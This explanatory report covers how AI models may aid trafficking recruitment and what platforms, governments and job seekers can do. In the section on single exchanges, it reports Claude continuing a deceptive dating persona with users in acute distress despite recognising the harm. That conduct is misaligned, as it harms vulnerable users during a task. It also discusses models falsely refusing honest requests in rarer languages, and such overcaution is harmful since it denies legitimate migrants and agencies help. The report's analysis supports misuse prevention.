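An explanation of how recruiters isolate applicants can contain the same facts as a message that isolates them, but only the message is ready for a recruiter to send. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for extremism. Its models should refuse to write a pamphlet recruiting for Islamic State, even with a disclaimer, but they can explain how such pamphlets work. For teaching, they can also quote a short piece of propaganda if they label it clearly and explain the harm.

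Fiction can depict deception without supplying a usable advert. A novelist might want a scene in which a recruiter charms a young man in a café and lies to him about a job in Thailand. The model can write the lies, the man's doubts and his mother's questions. The scene does not need a complete advert with a current salary, precise visa wording and instructions for applying. If someone could cut the advert out of the story and post it unchanged, the fictional setting does little to prevent its use in fraud.

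Researchers who test detection software are a harder case because they need adverts that resemble real ones. Anyone can claim to be a researcher in a chat, so the claim alone is weak grounds for producing realistic adverts in bulk. Adverts from closed cases would often serve researchers better than generated ones. Where the closed-case adverts are too old or too few, an AI developer could vet the research team and give it special access. Anthropic already offers adjusted safeguards to verified users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

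### How consistently do models refuse?

In mid-2024, the OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process asked two models to translate a threat to a potential victim. GPT-4o identified the request as potentially harmful. A small Llama 3.1 model running offline on a laptop refused it but translated a second version that seemed harmless. Both models are now long out of date. A false offer of office work contains no threat for a model to detect, and the two organisations point out that deceptive job adverts are even harder to identify as a safety problem.

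Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one developer of spying software. Its safeguards were less consistent when the individual tasks looked harmless. The figure comes from one user and a different crime, so it cannot be used to predict how often Claude would refuse a dishonest recruiter.

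None of this shows how models respond to requests in Bengali or Amharic. *Fraud-R1* covered English and Chinese, and it measured whether models recognised fraud, not whether they would decline to write it. If models raise false alarms about requests in Bengali as often as Hasan and colleagues found they did about emails, they will more often refuse honest agencies and migrants who write in Bengali. Models might also make the opposite error, such as missing a contradiction about visas in Amharic that they would notice in English. The OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process recommend that developers extend their safety features to relatively rare languages.

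A useful test would match each lawful request with a similar fraudulent one. For example, one might ask for an ad that promises a work permit to people with work visas, and the other for an ad that promises it to people who will travel as tourists. Native speakers would write both requests in each language, and researchers would count how often a model refused the lawful request or fulfilled the fraudulent one. Without the lawful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

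### What a single exchange cannot show

A model can respond sensibly to every message and still help run a large deception. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to write messages for invented people on a network of more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and users paid for messages and matches. In two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do.

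Anthropic reports that the deception was not visible in any exchange. The studio's standing instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Even the instruction that the personas never disclose they were automated might appear in an app whose users knew they were talking to AI, to keep the role-play convincing. The decisive fact was in the studio's advertising, which was not part of the chats.

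Better judgement within the chats would still have helped some users. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but kept playing the persona, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. Claude's constitution also forbids it to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. Following its constitution more strictly might have protected those users but would not have revealed the 4,700 personas.

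The purpose of recruitment text can be hard to see from a single request. Suppose a user asks for a Tagalog translation of an advert for hotel work in Dubai. The next day the same user asks for a timetable for collecting new staff from Bangkok airport, and a week later for a spreadsheet for deducting travel debts from wages. Each request could come from an honest employer, but together they are alarming because people who applied for work in Dubai seem to be arriving in Thailand already in debt.

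### Reviewing accounts and sharing findings

AI companies therefore also examine activity across many conversations and linked accounts. Automated systems can flag unusual patterns, and investigators can then read the requests together. In the Poipet case, the job adverts looked much more suspicious when read with the records of workers' debts. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about biological research. It often cannot tell a user's intent from technical questions, so it also wants to rely on evidence about the account and the user's institution.

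Verifying every recruiter in this way would be hard to justify for an ordinary task like translation. Small agencies and village subagents might not have the right papers, and a dishonest employer may hold a genuine licence. Checks would make more sense for customers who send large numbers of adverts or run automated chats with applicants.

A single company may have only part of the evidence. The dating-app studio used another developer's model to suggest replies for its human workers and an image model to make profile pictures. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the studio, alerted other AI companies and gave Apple and Google details of the apps. After the Poipet investigation, OpenAI also passed information to other companies and the authorities. With similar cooperation, investigators could connect an AI account that produced a false advert to the social media account that posted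 it and the phone number that applicants called.

Sharing flags between companies also makes mistakes more harmful. An automated system could mistake a charity that discusses trafficking every day for a trafficker, and an honest agency could lose access to several services at once if one company wrongly flagged it. OpenAI lets users appeal its decisions, but an appeal to one company may not correct other companies' records. Account review also requires companies to keep and read conversations, which may contain migrants' passport details or reveal that a migrant is in a country illegally.

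The person using a suspicious account may be a captive. The OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process want governments to encourage companies to report every case of AI misuse linked to suspected trafficking. These reports could help investigators find the compounds where victims are held, but they could also lead to victims being prosecuted, so a company's report should state that the user may be a victim. Banning the account is also risky, because a captive might be using it to find help.

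None of this works when a recruiter runs an open-weight model privately. The developer can then influence the model's responses mainly through the training it did before release. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that Meta trained Llama 2 on human feedback partly to make it less likely to help with crimes such as human trafficking. Such training can teach a model to refuse an openly criminal request, but the model still cannot connect a Dubai advert in one conversation with a Bangkok airport pickup in another.

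A project can also continue on open-weight models after a ban. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. A banned recruiter would likewise keep every advert the model had already translated.

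## What can platforms, governments and job seekers do?

Even with a convincing advert, a recruiter still has to reach people who will believe it. *New Frontiers*, by the OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process, describes three lines of defence against traffickers who use AI: the models, the digital platforms where people meet, and the people whom recruiters approach. Model refusals and account reviews do little to stop a recruiter who runs an open-weight model, so much depends on platforms and people. Governments are not one of the three lines, but they write the rules for platforms, license recruiters and control borders.

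AI lets fraudulent recruiters write text with almost no effort, so a measure that only forces them to write better adverts does not hinder them. It is harder for them to show a verified identity, an approved vacancy or a genuine exit stamp, and doing so may require accomplices who could talk to the police.

### Finding out who pays for an advert

A person needs only a user account to buy most adverts on Facebook or Instagram, and can open one with an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta, which owns both platforms, bans the account, the person can open another. Advertiser verification adds an identity check before the platform accepts any adverts. A dishonest recruiter then has to use their real identity, steal one or pay to borrow someone else's, and needs a new one after each ban.

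Meta's staff expected verification to reduce fraud, according to internal documents that Reuters (2025) reviewed. In the company's tests, scam adverts fell immediately by as much as 29% in places that made verification compulsory, such as Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that adverts for investment scams fell by 96% over a year, and those for impersonation scams by 94%. But Taiwan also threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert, opened a portal for public reports and built an AI system to scan adverts on Meta's platform. Verification therefore explains only part of the decline, and none of these figures is specific to job adverts.

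Meta's software showed many of the blocked adverts more often to users in other countries, and staff noted that the harm moved with them. This is a serious weakness against recruiters for scam compounds, who can look for workers in dozens of countries. A reporter who placed a test scam advert on Meta's platforms could target users in India and Brazil but not in Taiwan or Singapore (Taipei Times, 2025).

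Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or roughly $8 billion a year at 2024 levels. Reuters found that Meta had decided to verify them all only where the law required it. A Meta spokesman denied that the company had tried to weaken regulation, and said that user reports of scams had halved in a year. He also called verification "not a silver bullet", which is fair, because an advertiser such as Alabuga would probably pass an identity check, which establishes who paid for an advert but not whether the job exists.

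Platforms also have to decide how much suspicion justifies a ban. Horwitz and Tham, reporting for Reuters, found that Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold. Meta said the documents behind the Reuters report gave a selective view. A high threshold protects honest advertisers, but a recruiter who expects to sell workers to a compound for thousands of dollars each can afford a more expensive advert. Holding the advert until someone has phoned the employer would be a better response to moderate suspicion.

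### Free posts and private messages

Many recruiters never buy an advert, because posting in a Facebook job group is free. Figures from Australia suggest that limiting how many jobs an unverified account may post would achieve little on its own. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Job Scam Fusion Cell Final Report* (2025) describes a six-month taskforce of police, banks, job sites and technology companies, in which Meta removed about 29,000 accounts that were running job scams in Australian Facebook groups. Meta said that the scam accounts it disabled had made 840,000 posts there. Even if those 29,000 accounts wrote all of the posts, they averaged only 29 each, and a limit of one a week would have allowed 26 over the six months. The scammers reached people mainly by having so many accounts, so making new ones harder to open would probably work better, though strict identity checks would also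 exclude some honest village agents and small guesthouses.

Once the conversation moves to WhatsApp, encryption prevents the company from reading it. WhatsApp can act if a user reports the chat, which sends the company the five most recent messages in readable form. In a 30-day sample, the Australian centre found 70 people who had lost money in a job scam after contact through WhatsApp. None of them mentioned having reported it to WhatsApp, though they had been willing to report it on a government website. Screenshots are a poor substitute for reporting the chat because messaging companies worry that they may be fake.

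Reporting is probably even rarer among people who use less common languages. The OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process want technology companies to extend their safety tools to smaller language communities. For reporting, this could mean a form in Amharic and a reviewer who can read the Amharic messages submitted with it. In Australia, 18.8% of job-scam victims who lost money gave English as their second language, compared with 7.7% for other scams, and the centre believes they report less often than native speakers. A platform that assigns reviewers by number of reports would therefore neglect the communities that find reporting hardest. Offering reporting in smaller languages would plausibly help, but no trial seems to have measured the benefit.

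Removing fake employers' websites can also help. The Australian taskforce referred 935 job-scam sites for removal, and 768 were offline by the time it reported. One victim returned to a site hours after it went offline and realised the job was a scam before paying anything. But scammers often create ten or more copies of a site at once, and a recruiter for a scam compound who works entirely through chat does not need a website.

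### Platform duties in the EU and Britain

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content, and the largest to assess and reduce the risks their services create. These duties could cover deceptive job adverts, whether or not someone paid for them. In late 2025, the European Commission sent Meta a formal request for information about how it manages scam adverts, an early step well short of a fine, and told Reuters that there were doubts about the company's compliance.

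Britain is preparing more specific rules. In July 2026, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) published a draft code on fraudulent advertising with nearly 40 measures. Platforms would have to ban people who post scam adverts, stop them from opening new accounts, and check that anyone opening an advertising account in a company's name works for that company. They would also have to test their own AI advertising tools for misuse. The Taipei Times reporter found that one of Meta's tools generated new versions of the test advert to make it more enticing, so a recruiter may not need a separate chatbot.

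The code is not yet in force. The consultation closed on 2 October, and Ofcom has promised final versions by mid-2027, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*. Parliament must then approve the code, after which Ofcom could fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom's proposals cover only paid adverts on the largest services. They don't apply to free posts in job groups, although platforms already have separate duties to tackle fraud in ordinary posts. A social platform needs at least 7 million British users to qualify, which would exclude many job boards. The OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process have warned that hundreds of smaller platforms are vulnerable and lack the safety staff of the large ones. A jobseeker in Nairobi would benefit only if companies applied the British rules worldwide, and Meta's response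 to Taiwan's law suggests that they might not.

The draft code would require platforms to check that anyone advertising banking or investment services may legally do so, for example because they are on the financial regulator's register. A similar check could work well for recruitment. Ofcom's announcement includes none for overseas recruiters, but a platform could ask them for a licence number and confirm with the registered agency that it placed the advert. This would stop many false adverts, in any language, before anyone saw them.

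Regulators also need to measure compliance in ways platforms cannot predict. Japanese officials were judging Meta by searching its public advert library for scams. Reuters reports that Meta staff worked out which search terms people in Japan used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious adverts they found. Meta said it had removed these adverts from its platforms altogether, so users did benefit, but the officials' searches then made the remaining problem look smaller than it was. Platforms would find it harder to prepare for checks on a random sample of adverts.

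### Licences and job orders

A public register of licences can expose an unlicensed recruiter. India's foreign ministry lists registered recruiting agents on its eMigrate website. The CBI alleges that an unregistered recruiter sent two men from Rajasthan to Bangkok. If the men had known to search the website, they might have found that the recruiter was not registered. Philippine job orders add a check on dishonest agencies that have a real licence, because these agencies still have to produce an employer.

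Scammers can also use an official list to find trusted names to impersonate. The National Anti-Scam Centre, for example, had to act against scammers impersonating approved employers in an Australian scheme for workers from the Pacific islands. The phone numbers in a register therefore matter as much as the names, and governments should make sure that someone answers calls to them.

An agency's licence is also a weak guarantee of good treatment. Bazzi, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Information, Intermediaries, and International Migration*, surveyed Indonesian women who had worked abroad, mostly in private homes. Of those who used a government-approved agency, 70% had no weekly day off, 60% did not keep their own identity documents and 8% reported physical or sexual abuse. Women who used unapproved providers had worse conditions overall and earned about $66 a month less than women who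 used approved agencies, who averaged $347. They also had less schooling and were much more likely to work in the Middle East or North Africa, so the choice of agency may explain only part of the difference.

### Banning recruitment fees

A ban on charging workers recruitment fees is meant to stop them from arriving in debt. It also gives applicants a simple rule, which is to walk away from anyone who asks for money. The ban takes income from agents who live off fees, but it costs a compound's recruiter very little, because the compound pays the recruiter for each worker and can invent a debt for the worker later.

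Bans on recruitment fees are hard to enforce, and there seems to be no study of whether they reduce trafficking. The Philippines has long banned placement fees for domestic workers, yet Migrasia's *Indebted Before Departure* still documents financial exploitation by the country's recruiters. An agency can call the fee a training charge, send workers to a lender it has ties to, or have a village subagent collect cash without a receipt. A ban would probably work better if employers had to repay workers who had been charged, because employers are easier to find than subagents.

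### Exit checks

Immigration officers in the Philippines can interview departing travellers a second time and stop those they suspect are victims of trafficking or illegal recruitment. Recruiters may then lose the worker and any money they have spent on the ticket.

This screening also burdens other travellers. Officers stopped 32,404 people in 2022, and investigators later found that 472 of them, or 1.46% (about one in 69), were trafficking victims, according to ABS-CBN News' *New anti-trafficking travel rules suspended*. The Diplomat (2023) describes the 472 as victims of trafficking or illegal recruitment, which would make the share who were trafficked even lower. It also reports that officers stopped 13,764 people in the first five months of 2023, and mentions a tourist who missed her flight because she could not produce her college yearbook. The government issued stricter guidelines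 that year but suspended them because of strong opposition.

These figures probably understate the benefit. Some of the other 31,932 people may have been on their way to a compound, though investigators could not prove it, and the checks may have discouraged recruiters from using airports. The totals also do not separately count people who only lacked the right papers. In 2024 immigration officers referred 998 trafficking victims to the government's anti-trafficking council, according to the Inquirer's *BI referred over 990 human trafficking victims to IACAT in 2024*. Without the number of people stopped that year, this does not show whether the checks had become more precise.

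The Filipino Times' *Senate bill filed to reimburse passengers offloaded over unjust immigration delays* (2026) describes a proposal to repay travellers whom officers delay without good reason. The bill excludes suspected trafficking victims, so a traveller whom officers wrongly suspect of being trafficked might still lose the price of the ticket.

Recruiters have found ways around the checks. On 7 October 2026, officers at Manila's main airport stopped a 28-year-old man with a counterfeit exit stamp. He had been recruited for a customer service job and was travelling to Malaysia as a tourist. He said a contact inside the terminal had taken his passport and returned it with the stamp, according to Daily Tribune's *BI intercepts passenger with fake passport stamp at NAIA* (2026). The network therefore needed an accomplice at the airport, because AI could not help with this step. In other cases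 the accomplice may have been an official. A Philippine Senate resolution cites people recruited for scam work in Myanmar who said their passports had stamps before they reached the immigration counter.

### Do controls push people onto riskier routes?

Other recruiters avoid the airport. A 24-year-old woman who accepted a receptionist job in Myanmar through Telegram left the southern Philippines by boat in May 2025 and travelled through Malaysia to Cambodia. Her captors made her run romance scams for two months, then sold her to another company, according to Daily Tribune's *BI warns Filipinos vs ‘backdoor’ exits amid trafficking risks* (2026). Two men who had expected to be waiters or farm workers also left by small boat and ended up in a scam operation in Laos, according to Daily Tribune's *BI warns vs ‘backdoor’ exits after trafficking victims repatriated* (2026). Daily Tribune's *26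 trafficking victims from Malaysia return to the Philippines* (2026) reports that most of a group of 26 trafficking victims who returned from Malaysia in March 2026 had left the same way.

This supports a common objection to exit controls, that people who need the work will still go, but by a route where nobody can help them. The evidence is strongest for outright bans. After Nepal banned women from domestic work abroad, they kept leaving, but illegally, according to openDemocracy's *Labour migrants struggle to subvert anti-trafficking interventions in Nepal*. Indonesia banned most such work in 21 countries of the Middle East and North Africa in 2015. In a later survey by Bazzi and colleagues, 21% of the women who had used an approved agency had worked in that region anyway. The share was 45 percentage points higher among those who had used unapproved providers.

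The boat journeys are weaker evidence against airport interviews because they involve people who became victims and came home, and nobody knows how many others gave up a false job because an officer stopped them. Some of the passengers might have gone by sea even without the checks, since a boat also suits a recruiter who wants no record of the journey. Still, stopping people does not reduce their need for work, and even those who almost certainly know the danger may try to leave again. In May 2026, officers stopped two Filipinos who had already been trafficked to Cambodia and brought home the year before, according to Manila Bulletin's *BI chief alarmed over repeat trafficking victims* (2026).

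A better check would happen before the worker resigns and buys a ticket, and would focus on whether the employer, job order and visa are real. An officer who finds a false offer could then refer the applicant to a licensed agency with a real vacancy. Stopping someone at the airport would remain a last resort.

### Protecting victims from prosecution

Compound managers benefit when captives are too afraid of prosecution to ask for help. The non-punishment principle holds that states should not punish trafficking victims for offences their traffickers made them commit. Applying it weakens the threat of prosecution that keeps people in compounds, and survivors who feel safe can tell investigators who recruited them.

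Freedom Collaborative's *A new campaign highlights the hidden trafficking risks of overseas job offers* reports that in July 2026 two international networks, the Global Alliance Against Traffic in Women and La Strada International, also criticised authorities for failing to apply it, as ICAT has. Freedom Collaborative and its partners also argue that consistent screening and support would improve intelligence on online fraud, which is reasonable, though they give no figures.

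People who took part in scams willingly could pretend to be victims, especially when police detain hundreds of people in a raid. Officers therefore need time to ask about debts, confiscated passports and what the recruiter promised, and to compare the answers with what is on seized phones. Philippine officers referred the man with the counterfeit stamp to the anti-trafficking council for help and further investigation. If they had simply charged him, he would have had less reason to tell them about the contact in the terminal or the arrangement on Telegram.

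### "What the Job Ad Isn't Showing You"

IOM, the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process and Freedom Collaborative launched a campaign in July 2026 with funding from the British government. Survivors and local charities in South Asia and East Africa helped create it. Its main film follows a survivor from recruitment to the return home, and its website offers automatic translation and a list of helplines by country.

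The Regional Support Office of the Bali Process' *How to check a job offer* sets out the campaign's advice in six steps. The first four are to check the licence, employer, contract and visa. The last two are for applicants to discuss the offer with people they trust, and to stay at home if they cannot verify it. Worried relatives should offer to help with these checks instead of opposing the plan, since opposition may lead the applicant to hide it.

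Generative AI weakens one of the campaign's suggestions, which is to run the advert's photographs through an image search to check whether they were stolen. If a recruiter generates a new picture of an office, the search will find no earlier copy, and the applicant might take this as a good sign. Searching for a company's name with the word "scam" has a similar weakness if the company was invented recently.

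The advice to reject any job with upfront fees is safe but strict, because some countries allow agencies to charge them. Applicants there might have to turn down every lawful offer to follow it, so they may well ignore it.

### Does information change what migrants do?

The campaign is too new for anyone to know its effect, but researchers have tested similar ideas. In the most relevant trial, Bazzi and colleagues gave Indonesian women ratings of recruitment agencies. They asked nearly 7,000 returned migrants about their training, treatment and pay, and used the answers to grade the 59 agencies with at least 30 ratings. A report card listed the local agencies with their grades and smiling or frowning faces. The grades matched independent evidence reasonably well, including IOM's records of trafficking cases.

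The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into four groups. In 101 villages, women received the report card and an infographic about the benefits of a good agency. In 98 they received the infographic and a comic about a woman choosing an agency, in 101 they received all three, and in 100 they received nothing. Facilitators presented the material to 28,170 women at village meetings in late 2015. Over the next four years, the researchers followed 4,805 women who had said they were interested in migrating.

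The table shows the results of giving women the report card in addition to the comic and infographic. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the card had no effect. The q-value is more cautious because it adjusts for the number of outcomes tested.

| Outcome | Effect of adding the report card | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrated | 4.8 percentage points lower | 0.02 | 0.12 |
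| Used an agency in the bottom third for quality | 13 points lower | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Used an agency in the top third | 11.3 points higher | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Preparation before departure | 0.17 standard deviations better | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Job quality, excluding pay | 0.10 standard deviations better | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The fall in migration was 13% of the rate in the villages that received nothing, which implies that about 37% of the women there migrated. Women with the card were as keen to work abroad as before, so they were probably waiting for a better agency. The delay cost each woman an estimated $197 in expected earnings, about half a month's wages abroad. J-PAL's *Empowering Female Migrant Workers to Access Quality Overseas Placement Services in Indonesia* reports that women who received the card had two more weeks of training, were 10 percentage points more likely to sign a contract and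 were 8 points more likely to get a day off.

These effects are modest, and some could be due to chance. J-PAL notes that none of the three packages significantly changed the migration rate compared with no information. The trial also did not measure trafficking, and the women were choosing mainly between real agencies. But it is good evidence that specific information can lead people to choose better recruiters without deterring them from working abroad. This partly answers the objection that warnings drive people onto irregular routes, since the card gave women a better lawful option.

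Recruiters could not easily manipulate these grades, because researchers interviewed the returned workers directly. An online version that accepted anonymous reviews would be much easier to fill with AI-written praise. Ratings may also lead agencies to improve. Bazzi and colleagues cite research in Sri Lanka, where agencies invested in doing better on the criteria the government was about to use to rate them.

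General warnings have a weaker record. Innovations for Poverty Action's *HTRI Prevention Evidence Review* (2024) describes a programme in Gambia, Guinea and Senegal that used town meetings, theatre and video testimonies to explain the risks of irregular migration. The programme had no effect on people's intention to migrate irregularly in any of the three countries, although two other projects in the review did reduce such intentions. Stated intentions are also only a rough guide to what people will do when a job offer arrives.

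Innovations for Poverty Action's *Why Awareness Alone Cannot Prevent Human Trafficking* concludes from six years of research that campaigns reliably increase knowledge but rarely change behaviour on their own. In Nigeria, returned migrants' stories changed behaviour only among people who believed they could earn a living at home. In Guatemala, warnings about dangers specific to a community worked better than general ones. *Designing an Effective Human Trafficking Awareness Campaign* (Archer, Boittin and colleagues, 2018) found that in Nepal stories were more effective than plain facts, but that a graphic novel, a radio programme and a video worked about equally well. This evidence gives some support to the new campaign's use of a survivor's story. The campaign's checks will help most where applicants can find a lawful job instead.

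### AI tools that check an offer

Language models can translate false adverts, but they could also help workers check them. A worker would paste the advert into a chat in Bengali or Amharic, and the model would pick out the agency, employer, job and visa. Ordinary software would look up the agency and the job order in the government's register, and the model would explain the result in the worker's language. Workers would not have to search an unfamiliar government website in English.

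The greatest danger of a licence-checking tool is false reassurance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people receive deceptive offers and ten of them would travel without the tool. In 60 cases the tool finds no licence, and its warning cuts the number who travel from six to two. In the other 40 cases the recruiter has stolen the name of a licensed agency, so the tool finds a match. If that reassurance raises the number who travel from four to eight, the total is still ten and the tool has provided no overall protection.

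After finding a match, a better tool would show a warning that the agency exists but the recruiter may not work there, along with the agency's phone number from the register so that the job seeker can check. If half of the 40 people called and learned that the recruiter was a fraud, only four of the 40 would travel, and the total number travelling would fall from ten to six. The tool should never describe an offer as safe, because a register can't show whether a hotel manager will take a worker's passport.

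The tool could also make an honest agency look unlicensed, because the agency's name can have several spellings in Latin letters and a search might fail to find it. Language models sometimes invent facts, so the tool should show workers the official entry alongside the model's explanation. In countries without an up-to-date register, the tool would have to report that it cannot confirm whether an agency is licensed.

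Some people will need a human adviser. In a study of 3,000 refugees and asylum seekers in Greece, cited by Innovations for Poverty Action, personal advice from paralegals on WhatsApp improved knowledge more than a website did, although the website reached more people. A checking tool could handle the simple searches and, with the worker's permission, pass difficult cases to a migrant resource centre. The centre could then ring the employer, which many workers cannot afford to do or would find difficult in a foreign language.
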